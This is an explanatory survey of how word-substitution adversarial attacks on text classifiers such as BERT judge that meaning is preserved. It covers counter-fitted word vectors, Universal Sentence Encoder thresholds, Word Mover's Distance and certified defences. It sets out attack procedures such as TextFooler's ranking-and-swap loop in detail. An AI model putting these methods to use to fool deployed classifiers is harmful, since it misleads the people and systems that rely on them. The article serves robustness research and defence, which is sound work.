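# Word-level, sentence-level and contextual similarity measures for adversarial text edits

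## How word-substitution attacks decide that meaning is preserved

An adversarial word substitution replaces one or more words in a text so that a language model makes a mistake, although the right answer stays the same. Researchers mostly test these substitutions on classifiers, programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative or news items by topic, to find out how easily they can be fooled. The model under attack is called the victim model, and an edited text that fools it is an adversarial example. In a typical case from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), the attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" in a review to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and made a few similar changes, and the classifier's output went from negative to positive.

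A classifier that changes its answer after a word substitution has made a mistake only if the two versions of the text mean the same thing. If the attack replaced "terrible" with "superb", the classifier would be right to change its answer. An attack tries too many edits for a person to check each one. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that its program, TextFooler, queried BERT, a language model from Google, an average of 1,134 times per film review. Software therefore checks each edit by computing a similarity score and accepts the edit if the score clears a threshold. Some scores compare two words without looking at the sentence, some compare two whole texts, and some compare words as their sentences use them. People who later read the accepted edits found that many had changed the meaning.

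### Why "small" has to mean "same meaning"

Adversarial examples came to text from image recognition, where an attacker changes many pixels by amounts too small to see. If the total change in pixel values stays under some bound, a viewer sees the same picture. This doesn't work for text, where "all changes are perceptible", as Alzantot and colleagues put it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) likewise observes that two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. In that study, changing "film" to "films" flipped BERT's output on one review, and a reader can see even that small edit.

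Image attacks limit the size of the change they make. Alzantot and colleagues reject applying such a limit to text by representing words as points in space and permitting only short moves, because this still assumes that readers won't notice when a neighbouring word replaces the original. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) adopts the image definition, requiring the size of the change, ‖Δx‖, to stay below some ε, but its algorithm never computes that quantity. It swaps in synonyms and relies on a dictionary to keep the change small. This approach is usual in the field. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) describes text attacks as placing linguistic constraints on the chosen words where an image attack would limit distance.

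### The goal as a formula

Jin and colleagues state the attacker's goal as two conditions. With F for the victim, x for the original text and x' for the edited one, they are

F(x') ≠ F(x) and S(x, x') ≥ ε

where S is a similarity function and ε is the lowest score the attacker will tolerate. Morris and colleagues generalise the second condition to a list of yes-or-no tests, the constraints, every one of which an edit must pass. A similarity threshold is one such constraint, and a grammar check or a cap on the number of changed words would be another.

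In most of these attacks S is a cosine similarity. A sentence encoder, usually the Universal Sentence Encoder of 2018 (USE), turns each text into a vector, and the score for two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The same formula works for vectors that stand for single words.

Jin and colleagues call any x' that meets both conditions valid, which is a generous use of the word. The formula requires a high similarity score, but a high score is evidence of preserved meaning only to the extent that the score measures meaning well. In the stricter sense, an edit is valid when people judge that it keeps the meaning, and the formula doesn't guarantee that.

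How often an attack meets the two conditions also depends on what else it may do. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define the attack success rate as the number of texts an attack successfully perturbs divided by the number it attempts. To compare defences fairly they fix the other limits: a USE similarity of at least 0.84, at most 50 candidate words for each original word, and no more changed words than 30% of a news item or 10% of a film review, which is longer. They also cap the queries at 50 times the length of the text. (They write the first condition as F(x') ≠ y, with y the true label. This comes to the same thing if the attack starts from texts that the victim gets right.)

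### The attack loop

TextFooler's procedure is a good one to follow in detail, because many other attacks vary it. Take a review x that the victim classifies correctly as Y. The attack first ranks the words. It deletes each word w in turn, queries the victim, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

I(w) = F_Y(x) − F_Y(x without w)

If deleting a word flips the prediction, the attack adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's score. It then discards stop words such as "the" and "when" and starts with the highest-ranked word that remains.

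Next, TextFooler builds a candidate set of words that could replace that word. It looks up the word's static vector, a single list of numbers that represents the word in all its uses, and takes the 50 nearest neighbours whose cosine similarity to it is high enough. The vectors are counter-fitted, meaning that their makers moved listed synonyms closer together and listed antonyms further apart.

The attack then uses a part-of-speech tagger to remove candidates of the wrong word class. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the text, compares the result with the original using USE, and discards candidates that score below ε. It then queries the victim with the remaining texts. If any of them change the predicted label, the attack stops and returns whichever of those has the highest USE score. If none do, it keeps the swap that most reduced the victim's confidence in Y and moves on to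 the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words.

The attack uses similarity scores to collect each word's neighbours, to filter the edited texts, and to choose among several edited texts that worked. Because of this last step, USE partly determines which adversarial examples appear in the results. Against BERT on film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words.

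Recent attacks still score similarity, but they differ in how they compute or use the score. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) stops changing words once similarity falls below a threshold. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a model as the attacker, with a reward that combines the victim's loss of confidence with a USE score, using an adjustable weight between the two. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) replaces the encoder with a language model that rates similarity from 1 to 10, and applies a threshold to that rating. It describes a trade-off that also applies to the older attacks, in which a higher threshold keeps edits closer to the original but makes it harder to find one that works.

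### Measures that ignore the sentence and measures that use it

A context-free measure is a function d(w, w') of two words and nothing else. The cosine between two static vectors is the standard example. A context-sensitive measure, d(w, w' | x, i), also takes the text x and the position i at which w stands, and it can return different values for the same two words in different texts. (Some attacks use a distance and some a similarity, which only turns the inequality round.)

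A sentence-level measure takes two whole texts as input, while a context-sensitive measure can give the same swap different scores in different surroundings. A measure can have either property without the other. For example, a program that looks up the static-vector similarity of every swapped pair and returns the lowest takes whole texts as input, but it is context-free because a swap that is the only one in a text gets the same score in every text. A program that compares just two words can be context-sensitive if it first computes a vector for each word from the sentence around it. Sentence encoders have both properties, since their score for a given swap varies from text to text, but the variation may have little to do with meaning. In a review of two hundred words, one swapped word is a small part of the whole, so the score may barely change whatever the swap was.

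The words around a substitution matter because most common words have several senses. WordNet, a lexical database of English, lists each word's senses and gives synonyms for each sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, use the example review "I highly recommend it". In this review, "recommend" means "express a good opinion of", for which WordNet offers "commend". The word can also mean "push for something", as when a travel agent recommends staying at home during a pandemic, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". "I highly commend it" is a little stiff but keeps the review's meaning, whereas "I highly urge it" changes it.

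A context-free measure assigns one similarity score to "recommend" and "commend" and one to "recommend" and "urge", regardless of the sentence, so it either accepts a candidate in both sentences or rejects it in both. According to WordNet, "commend" fits only the review and "urge" fits only the travel agent sentence. The measure therefore gets exactly two of the four decisions right, whatever the threshold. Better static vectors would not help, and neither would a part-of-speech check, since all the words are verbs.

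### Five attacks and their filters

Most of the evidence about these measures comes from five attacks from 2018 to 2020. *TextAttack* (2020), a Python library that reimplements many attacks, splits each attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation (the step that proposes candidates) and a search method. The transformation and the constraints are the parts relevant to preserving meaning.

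GeneticAttack, by Alzantot and colleagues, takes a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors, drops any more than 0.5 away, and keeps the four that a language model scores highest in the surrounding text. It uses no sentence encoder. It picks the words to change at random, favouring words with many close neighbours.

TextFooler uses the same kind of vectors and adds the part-of-speech check and USE, so it combines a context-free measure with a sentence-level one. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler paper gives the word-level threshold as a cosine of 0.7, but Morris and colleagues and Chiang and Lee both report 0.5.

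PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, draws its candidates from the WordNet synonyms of every sense of a word, so "urge" is among its candidates for the film review. If the word is a name, PWWS adds to the candidates another name of the same type that never occurs in texts of the correct class. It doesn't use a similarity score. TextAttack's code for PWWS imports only two constraints, which prevent it from changing stop words or changing the same word twice.

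The remaining two attacks get their candidates from BERT, a masked language model trained to predict hidden words from the words around them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible and takes BERT's top predictions for its position, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. It uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms in sentiment tasks and filters the edited texts with a USE threshold.

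Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, do hide the word, and then filter BERT's 50 best guesses by part of speech and by a USE cosine of at least 0.8. They turned to BERT because static vectors can suggest "broke" for "poor" in a sentence about restaurant service. They also concede the opposite danger: for "the food was good" BERT may suggest "bad", which suits the gap perfectly and reverses the meaning. (Chiang and Lee describe the two attacks the other way round, with BERT-Attack hiding the word and BAE leaving it visible. The attacks' own papers have it as here.)

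### Meaning, label, grammar and suspicion

Attackers usually try to preserve meaning so that the correct label stays the same and a changed output counts as a mistake. Morris and colleagues point out that an edit can preserve meaning and still change the correct label. For example, an attack on a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English might replace "why" with "wherefore". Even a perfect measure of meaning would accept this edit, because the passage still means the same thing, but the correct label may now be different. If it is, a classifier that changes its output has made no error.

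Substitutions can also change the facts of a text while keeping its topic. Chiang and Lee reprint a news item in which TextFooler changed arthritis patients in Singapore to bursitis patients in Malaysia, an edit that probably wouldn't move the story to a different section of a newspaper.

Preserving meaning is separate from preserving grammar. Morris and colleagues illustrate this with a line from Shakespeare. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" keeps the original meaning despite its grammatical error, while replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day" changes the meaning without introducing an error. An edit can also preserve both meaning and grammar and still look altered, as "Am I gonna compare thee" does to anyone who knows the sonnet. The properties an attacker needs to preserve depend on the situation. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct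 grammar, but people who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and don't mind, provided its meaning is unchanged.

Studies sometimes combine these requirements into one score. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators gave each text a single "naturalness" rating that covered both its grammar and how likely it was to come from the original data. The five attacks' filters also cover the requirements unevenly. Part-of-speech tags and language-model scores relate to grammar and fit, USE is meant to measure meaning, and none of the attacks separately checks that the correct label still applies. The closest check is BERT-Attack's antonym filter, which runs only on sentiment tasks, where replacing a word with its opposite can easily reverse the correct label.

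## Distance between static word vectors

GeneticAttack and TextFooler rely on counter-fitting to keep antonyms apart, so they have no antonym filter like BERT-Attack's. Counter-fitting separates antonyms quite well, but it doesn't stop static vectors from mixing a word's senses together.

### Why opposites end up close together

Programs learn static vectors by counting which words occur near each other in a large collection of text. This method relies on the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. A typical example is GloVe, a set of vectors from 2014 that many attacks start from. Its training adjusts the vectors until the dot product for each pair of words, plus a constant for each word, is close to the logarithm of how often the two occur together. Two words that often appear near the same other words therefore get similar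 vectors, even if they rarely occur together.

Static vectors often place antonyms close together, as they do synonyms, because both tend to appear beside the same words; a hotel, for example, can be expensive or inexpensive. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list the five GloVe vectors nearest to "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". The five nearest to "east" are all other compass directions. The vectors also fail to separate similarity from association, so the nearest neighbours of "British" include "American" and "Australian". An attack that took its replacement words directly from these lists would often change or reverse a text's meaning.

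Training also gives each spelling a single vector, so the noun "might", meaning strength, shares its vector with the auxiliary verb in "it might rain". Training combines the counts for both uses, so the vector ends up between the positions that separate vectors would have had, and closer to the more common use.

### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues developed counter-fitting while working on dialogue systems that help people find restaurants, where a program that treats "cheap" as a rephrasing of "expensive" will send the user to the wrong place. Counter-fitting adjusts existing word vectors using a list of antonym pairs (Ant) and a list of synonym pairs (Syn). It measures distance as d(u, v) = 1 − cos(u, v), so vectors at right angles are 1 apart. In the notation used here, v is a word's old vector and v′ is its new one. The method looks for new vectors that minimize the sum of three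 penalties.

The first penalty pushes antonyms apart:

AR = Σ max(0, 1 − d(v′_u, v′_w)), summed over the pairs (u, w) in Ant

An antonym pair with a cosine of 0.7 has a distance of 0.3, so it adds 0.7 to the total penalty. A pair's penalty reaches zero when its vectors are at right angles, and it stays at zero if they move further apart.

The second pulls synonyms together:

SA = Σ max(0, d(v′_u, v′_w) − γ), summed over the pairs (u, w) in Syn

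Here γ is the distance at which a synonym pair counts as close enough. Mrkšić and colleagues set it to 0, so the method stops pulling listed synonyms together only when their vectors point in exactly the same direction.

The third keeps the original neighbourhoods together:

VSP = Σ_i Σ_(j in N(i)) max(0, d(v′_i, v′_j) − d(v_i, v_j))

N(i) contains the words that started within a distance of 0.2 of word i, which means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The penalty applies only when one of these neighbours ends up further from word i than it started. When a listed word moves, its original neighbours therefore tend to move with it, so the method can also affect words that are on neither list.

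The three penalties have equal weight, and the procedure takes less than two minutes on a laptop. The synonym and antonym lists came from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and from WordNet, which supplied only antonyms. They contain 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The antonym pairs cover at most about a third of the vocabulary, so the indirect effects matter.

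Mrkšić and colleagues tested the result on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The rank correlation between cosines and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for Paragram, a set of vectors whose training had already used PPDB. Using only the WordNet antonyms produced the same gain for Paragram. An individual rater's correlation with the combined ratings averages 0.78, slightly above the 0.74 of the best vectors.

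Counter-fitting corrected eight of the 17 pairs that the Paragram vectors had badly misranked, and five of those eight were on neither list. It corrected "north"/"south" and "sunrise"/"sunset", but left "bride"/"groom" and "breakfast"/"dinner" too similar. Swapping the words in either of these last two pairs changes the facts of a text, even though they are not opposites in the way that "north" and "south" are. Counter-fitting also leaves some words close together because they are associated. The nearest neighbours of "British" in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors still include "London" and "BBC", neither of which could replace it in a sentence.

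Counter-fitting cannot repair the mixing of senses, because each word still has only one vector. It may make the mixing worse. If the synonym list pairs "recommend" with both "commend" and "urge", the second penalty pulls both words towards "recommend" and so towards each other, although "commend" and "urge" are not synonyms. The antonym list also doesn't distinguish between senses, since Mrkšić and colleagues counted two words as antonyms if any of their senses were opposed.

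Later work improved counter-fitting without changing this. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduced a successor, Attract-Repel, on the grounds that counter-fitting moves each word pair without considering its position relative to other words. Both methods also need long lists of synonyms and antonyms. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes this requirement as a serious bottleneck for Turkish, where one stem produces a huge number of word forms and existing dictionaries cover too few of them.

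### Three meanings of "within 0.5"

Many attacks set their word-distance limit at 0.5, but this can be a minimum cosine similarity or a maximum Euclidean distance. TextFooler's paper and its program differ on the minimum cosine, and a comment in TextAttack's version gives it as 0.5, based on an analysis of the released code. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) defines a word's synonyms as all words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted GloVe vectors. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) uses the same limit and keeps at most the eight nearest words.

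The two kinds of limit are easy to convert if the vectors have length 1. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos(u, v)

A Euclidean distance of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a cosine of 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875, and a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1. TextAttack uses a third measure, the squared distance, because its distance function sums the squared differences without taking the square root. Chiang and Lee list GeneticAttack's limit as a squared distance. A squared distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.75.

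| Limit as written | Where it appears | Lowest cosine | Largest Euclidean distance | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine at least 0.5 | TextFooler's code | 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° |
| Cosine at least 0.7 | TextFooler's paper | 0.7 | 0.77 | 46° |
| Squared distance at most 0.5 | TextAttack's distance function | 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° |
| Euclidean distance at most 0.5 | Wang and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | 0.875 | 0.50 | 29° |

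OpenAttack, another library of text attacks, has a setting that switches between Euclidean and cosine distance. The default is a maximum Euclidean distance of 0.5. A user who switches to cosine distance without changing the threshold lowers the minimum cosine similarity from 0.875 to 0.5.

All of this assumes vectors of length 1. Counter-fitting's penalties depend only on angles, so they don't fix the lengths, and if two vectors both had length 2, a distance of 0.5 would require a cosine of 0.969. The original GloVe vectors are longer than 1. Yang and colleagues give the average distance between words as 8.54 in models that start from GloVe, and two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. On that scale, hardly any word would have a neighbour within 0.5. But *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used counter-fitted vectors with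 a distance limit and found neighbours for about half of a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The counter-fitted vectors must therefore be much shorter than the originals. These numbers are consistent with length 1 but don't prove it, so a cosine of 0.875 is best treated as an approximate equivalent of a distance of 0.5.

It is also not always clear which vectors an attack used. Chiang and Lee describe TextFooler's vectors as counter-fitted GloVe, while a comment in TextAttack's code describes them as counter-fitted Paragram. A cosine threshold of 0.5 may admit different words in the two sets of vectors.

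Mrkšić and colleagues used distance to find rephrasings of terms such as "cheap". For each set of vectors, they chose the radius that gave the best results on separate development data. The attacks reused the vectors but applied one radius to every word and task.

### Does the cosine separate good swaps from bad ones?

Chiang and Lee tested this on attacks that other researchers had already run against a BERT classifier that sorts news items from the AG-News collection into four topics. The attacks targeted 7,600 test items averaging about 39 words. The TextFooler attack succeeded on 81% of its attempts and the PWWS attack on 57%.

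For every word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee used a program to decide which WordNet sense the word had in its sentence. They then collected several groups of possible replacements. One group held the synonyms for that sense, which they treat as the valid swaps. The others held synonyms for the word's other senses, its antonyms, its inflected and derived forms (such as "recommends" or "recommendation" for "recommend"), and random words from the news items. They computed the counter-fitted cosine between the original word and each replacement.

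If the cosine worked as a filter, the right-sense synonyms would score higher than everything else. Chiang and Lee mixed these synonyms with one group of bad swaps at a time and measured how well a threshold could separate the two. At a given threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises all thresholds in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation.

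| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Inflected and derived forms | 0.433 |

The figure for antonyms is partly a success for counter-fitting, but the test largely covers pairs that counter-fitting had already separated. Chiang and Lee took their antonyms from WordNet, as Mrkšić and colleagues had when they compiled the list of pairs to push apart. The test therefore gives little information about opposites that WordNet doesn't list.

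The 0.627 figure matters most for attacks, and Chiang and Lee call a detector with that score far from useful. They compare it with 0.5 for random guessing, but that baseline is right only when the two groups are the same size, because a random detector's area under the curve equals the share of right-sense synonyms in the mixture. If those synonyms were a minority, 0.627 would be further above chance than the comparison with 0.5 suggests. Even so, no threshold would make the detector a reliable filter.

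The result for word forms has a practical consequence. Forms of the same word tend to score higher than true synonyms do, so a stricter threshold discards "commend" before it discards "recommends". A version of TextFooler with a word-level threshold of 0.9 shows the effect. In the same AG-News data, word forms made up 5% of ordinary TextFooler's swaps and 43% of the stricter version's. One of its edits turned a "Recall Vote" into a "Recall Voted". (The stricter version also had a higher sentence-level threshold and a grammar checker, so the word-level threshold may not account for the whole change.)

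PWWS also ignores context when it takes synonyms from WordNet. Chiang and Lee sorted the 26,600 swaps in its 4,140 successful attacks and found that 20.2% were synonyms for the word's sense in the sentence, 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense, and about 3.8% were forms of the same word. In one example, "blood" became "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood. In another, "A company" became "amp company", because "A" can stand for ampere. An appendix to the same paper gives slightly different figures for these swaps, with 16.2% in the right sense and 73.2% in a wrong one.

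### WordNet as the answer key

These percentages depend on WordNet and on the software that assigned the senses. Chiang and Lee used a simple method from NLTK, a Python language toolkit, that picks the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence. It sometimes picks the wrong sense, and then a good synonym counts as bad and a bad one may count as good. Such errors make the two groups of synonyms more alike, so they lower the 0.627 and make the PWWS count less accurate. WordNet also divides senses finely, and a reader might accept some swaps between closely related senses.

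A WordNet synonym isn't always a good replacement either. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a synonym may clash with the words around it. They treat a WordNet match as a minimum requirement because, they argue, a word that isn't even a synonym is unlikely to preserve the meaning. This is usually right, but their data includes an exception. In the headline "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", "Announces" would be a good replacement for "Sets", but WordNet doesn't list the two as synonyms. No human raters checked the swaps that fell outside all of WordNet's categories.

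The exact shares are therefore uncertain. The ranking of the groups is more trustworthy because it is consistent with how counter-fitting works. The method pushes listed antonyms apart but has no step that separates the senses of a word.

Human ratings of word pairs provide a check that doesn't depend on WordNet's list of senses. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2023), in *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, compared a range of models with several sets of ratings. They found that word vectors matched the ratings reasonably well overall but could not account for people's judgements of antonyms or of words with several senses. They attribute this to people supplying a context even when they see only two words. In SimLex, for example, people rated "strength" and "might" as similar, presumably because "strength" made them think of the noun "might", while the Paragram vectors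 put the pair among the least similar. Fodor and colleagues also found that adding context from general text and dictionaries to the vectors of transformer models (the family that includes BERT) brought them significantly closer to the ratings. If context helps predict how people rate isolated pairs, it should matter at least as much for a word inside a sentence.

### Why people still use a context-free measure

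The main advantage of a context-free measure is that a researcher can list every permitted swap before an attack begins. Looking up a cosine also takes almost no computing, and two laboratories with the same vectors and the same limit get the same candidate set.

This last property solves a problem in GeneticAttack. That attack recomputes a word's neighbours from the already altered text and may change the same word several times, so small steps can add up to a large change. On vectors of length 1, a single step of 0.5 covers an angle of at most 29°, so four steps are enough to cross the 90° that counter-fitting puts between antonyms. Jia and colleagues found that such chains exist. When they grouped all words connected by chains of neighbours, 19,122 of their 50,000 words fell into a single group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

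Jia and colleagues therefore fixed the permitted words in advance, based on the original text, and allowed only one change per position. Wang and colleagues did the same, and in their attack the fixed list also saves time. A search that queries the victim model must try every candidate, but Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of each swap from the gradient, the direction in which changing the word's vector would most increase the model's error. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the two words' vectors and choose the synonym with the highest product. This made the attack about 20 times faster than earlier ones, fast enough to produce new adversarial examples throughout a model's training.

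### Guarantees over a fixed list

A fixed list also allows a stronger kind of defence, a certificate. Let S(x, i) be the set of words permitted at position i of a text x, including the original word. The attacker can reach any text that takes one word from each set. The choices multiply, so about 33 words with eight neighbours each give more than 10³¹ versions, which is the median for the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used. Nobody can test them all, so a failed attack does not prove that a model is safe.

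Jia and colleagues prove it for many texts by a technique called interval bound propagation. For each position, they take the vectors of all permitted words and note the lowest and highest value of each coordinate:

l_ij = min φ(w)_j and u_ij = max φ(w)_j, over the words w in S(x, i)

where φ(w) is the victim's own vector for w. They then work out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each later quantity in the model could take. If a coordinate runs from −0.1 to 0.5 and the next step doubles it and adds 1, the result runs from 0.8 to 2.0. At the end there is an interval for the model's final scores. If the correct label wins everywhere in that interval, no combination of permitted swaps can change the answer. The intervals also include values that no actual word produces, so a model may be safe on a text that the method fails to certify, but a certificate is never wrong about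 the permitted swaps.

This method certifies almost no predictions by ordinary models, because their intervals are too wide. Jia and colleagues therefore trained models to minimise a weighted sum of the usual error and the upper bound on the worst-case error. On film reviews, their best model was certifiably correct on 74.2% of test texts, and GeneticAttack reduced its accuracy only to 75.0%, so the bound was nearly tight. The same attack reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy to 7.9%. However, the robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Checking 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to single-character changes as well as synonyms.

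The technique suits small models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that it gave no usable bounds for BERT, because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers. Other certificates avoid this problem because they do not depend on the model's structure, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes this approach as applicable to any model. One of these certificates, SAFER, has a problem similar to the chains from "good" to "bad". According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's random word changes link many unrelated words, and its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% while it gained some robustness.

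Yang and colleagues use the fixed list but do not seek a guarantee. They train the victim model's own word vectors so that listed synonyms lie close together and randomly chosen words lie further away. This is similar to counter-fitting inside the victim model. Against GeneticAttack on film reviews, one such model kept 81.4% accuracy, compared with 76.0% for the method of Jia and colleagues and 66.8% for that of Wang and colleagues. They tested on 1,000 reviews, and a better search than the attacks they tried might lower these scores. To make the comparison fair, they kept the limit of eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in all their experiments. The scores therefore apply to swaps from that list and may not carry over to an attack that draws on 50 neighbours with a cosine of 0.5.

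A certificate has the same restriction. It covers every combination of the listed swaps, but no swap outside the list and no insertion, deletion or rephrasing. Words missing from the counter-fitted vocabulary have no permitted replacements, so training for certificates can lead a model to base its answers on those words, which the attacker cannot change. Jia and colleagues noticed this and deleted all such words from the film reviews.

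A certificate also doesn't establish that the listed swaps preserve meaning. Jia and colleagues relied on earlier human checks of GeneticAttack's examples and used a language model to remove swaps that made the text much less probable, but some doubtful swaps still got through. The edits that fooled their ordinarily trained model included changing "some of the worst writing" to "some of the toughest writing" and, in a review full of praise, "incredible" to "unthinkable". A certificate guarantees that the model gives the same label to every text the attacker can reach, so if a listed swap changes the correct label, the certified model is guaranteed to get the edited text wrong.

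## Similarity between sentence embeddings

A sentence encoder's score for a word swap can change with the surrounding text, unlike the distance between static word vectors. TextFooler and BAE both use the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to reject bad edits that passed their earlier checks, but tests suggest that USE cannot distinguish most of these edits from good ones.

### From a text to one vector

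*Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes two models of that name, each of which turns an English text into a vector of 512 numbers. The more accurate one is a transformer. It gives each word a vector that depends on all the other words and their order, adds these vectors, and divides the sum by the square root of the number of words. The division doesn't change the vector's direction, so it has no effect on a cosine. The faster one, a deep averaging network, averages fixed vectors for each word and each pair of adjacent words, then passes the average through several layers. It gets information about word order only from the adjacent pairs.

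Cer and colleagues trained each model on several tasks at once. In one, the model uses a sentence's vector to predict the sentences around it, and in another it matches remarks in a conversation with their replies. The text came from Wikipedia, web news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums. They also used labelled sentence pairs from SNLI, in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

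Of these sources, only SNLI directly penalises a model for confusing a sentence with its opposite. Training a model to predict neighbouring sentences may even encourage the confusion. "The hotel was cheap" and "The hotel was expensive" could come before many of the same sentences, so this training does little to separate their embeddings. Static vectors place "cheap" near "expensive" for much the same reason.

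To compare two texts, Cer and colleagues convert the cosine of their vectors into an angle and express it as a share of a half-turn:

sim(u, v) = 1 − arccos(cos(u, v)) / π

They found that this angular similarity works better on average than the raw cosine. Both measures rank pairs in the same order, because the angle shrinks as the cosine grows. But they give the same pair different scores, so a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the other.

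Cer and colleagues checked the scores against the STS Benchmark, which contains sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The correlation with the ratings was 0.782 for the transformer and 0.719 for the averaging network. This is good evidence that USE measures something related to meaning, but the benchmark covers a much wider range of similarity than an attack does. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, describes the rating scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Sentences on different topics get 0, those that share only a topic get 0.2, and those that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important get 0.6. A model can do well on this scale by recognising topics. An attack's filter compares texts that share a topic and nearly all their words, so it has to make fine distinctions near the top of the scale.

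### A whole-text score from static vectors

A whole-text score can compare texts of different lengths and reflect the combined effect of several word substitutions, which a distance between two words can't. If the score depends on word order, it can also change when two words switch places.

Word Mover's Distance does only some of this. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, remove stop words from each text and give each remaining word a weight equal to its share of what is left. The distance is the lowest total cost of moving the weights of one text onto the words of the other:

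WMD = min Σ_ij T_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖

Here x_i is the static vector of word i, and T_ij is the weight that moves from word i in the first text to word j in the second. Each word in the first text must send out all of its weight, and each word in the second must receive exactly its own weight. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and "The President greets the press in Chicago" have no content word in common, but each word in one has a close counterpart in the other. The distance between them is 1.07, while "The band gave a concert in Japan" is 1.63 from the Chicago sentence.

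Replacing one word w with w' in a text of n equally weighted words gives a Word Mover's Distance of exactly d(w, w')/n between the old and new texts, where d is the distance between the two word vectors. Moving a weight of 1/n from w to w' and leaving the other words alone turns the old text into the new one, so the Word Mover's Distance can't be larger than d(w, w')/n. Kusner and colleagues prove that it is never less than the distance between the two texts' average vectors, which is also d(w, w')/n here because all the other words cancel.

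Word Mover's Distance compares whole texts, but the distance for a single word swap depends only on the two words and the length of the text. It also ignores word order, so the distance between "The snake bites the tiger" and "The tiger bites the snake" is zero. Removing stop words can also hide changes, since common stop-word lists include "not".

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses Word Mover's Distance to constrain an attack that rephrases whole sentences and then replaces single words. Both steps require a similarity of at least 0.75, on a scale where 1 means identical. When the attack replaces a word, it compares the old word directly with the new one, so the score depends only on the distance between their vectors. This is much stricter than checking the whole sentence, where the distance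 would be averaged over all the words, and a pair of words that fails might easily pass inside a 20-word sentence.

### Why one swap barely moves the vector

Dividing by n has a similar effect on sentence encoders. In a toy model, a text has n words, each word has a vector of length 1, and the encoder just averages the vectors, which are all orthogonal to each other. An attack replaces w with w'. The vectors of these two words have a cosine of c, and the vector of w' is also orthogonal to those of the other words.

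The cosine is the same for sums as for averages, so it is enough to compare sums. Each sum has a squared length of n. In the dot product of the two sums, the n − 1 unchanged words contribute 1 each and the swapped pair contributes c. The sentence cosine is therefore

(n − 1 + c) / n = 1 − (1 − c)/n

| Cosine between the swapped words | 15 words | 40 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (related) | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
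| 0 (unrelated) | 0.933 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| −1 (opposite directions) | 0.867 | 0.950 | 0.990 |

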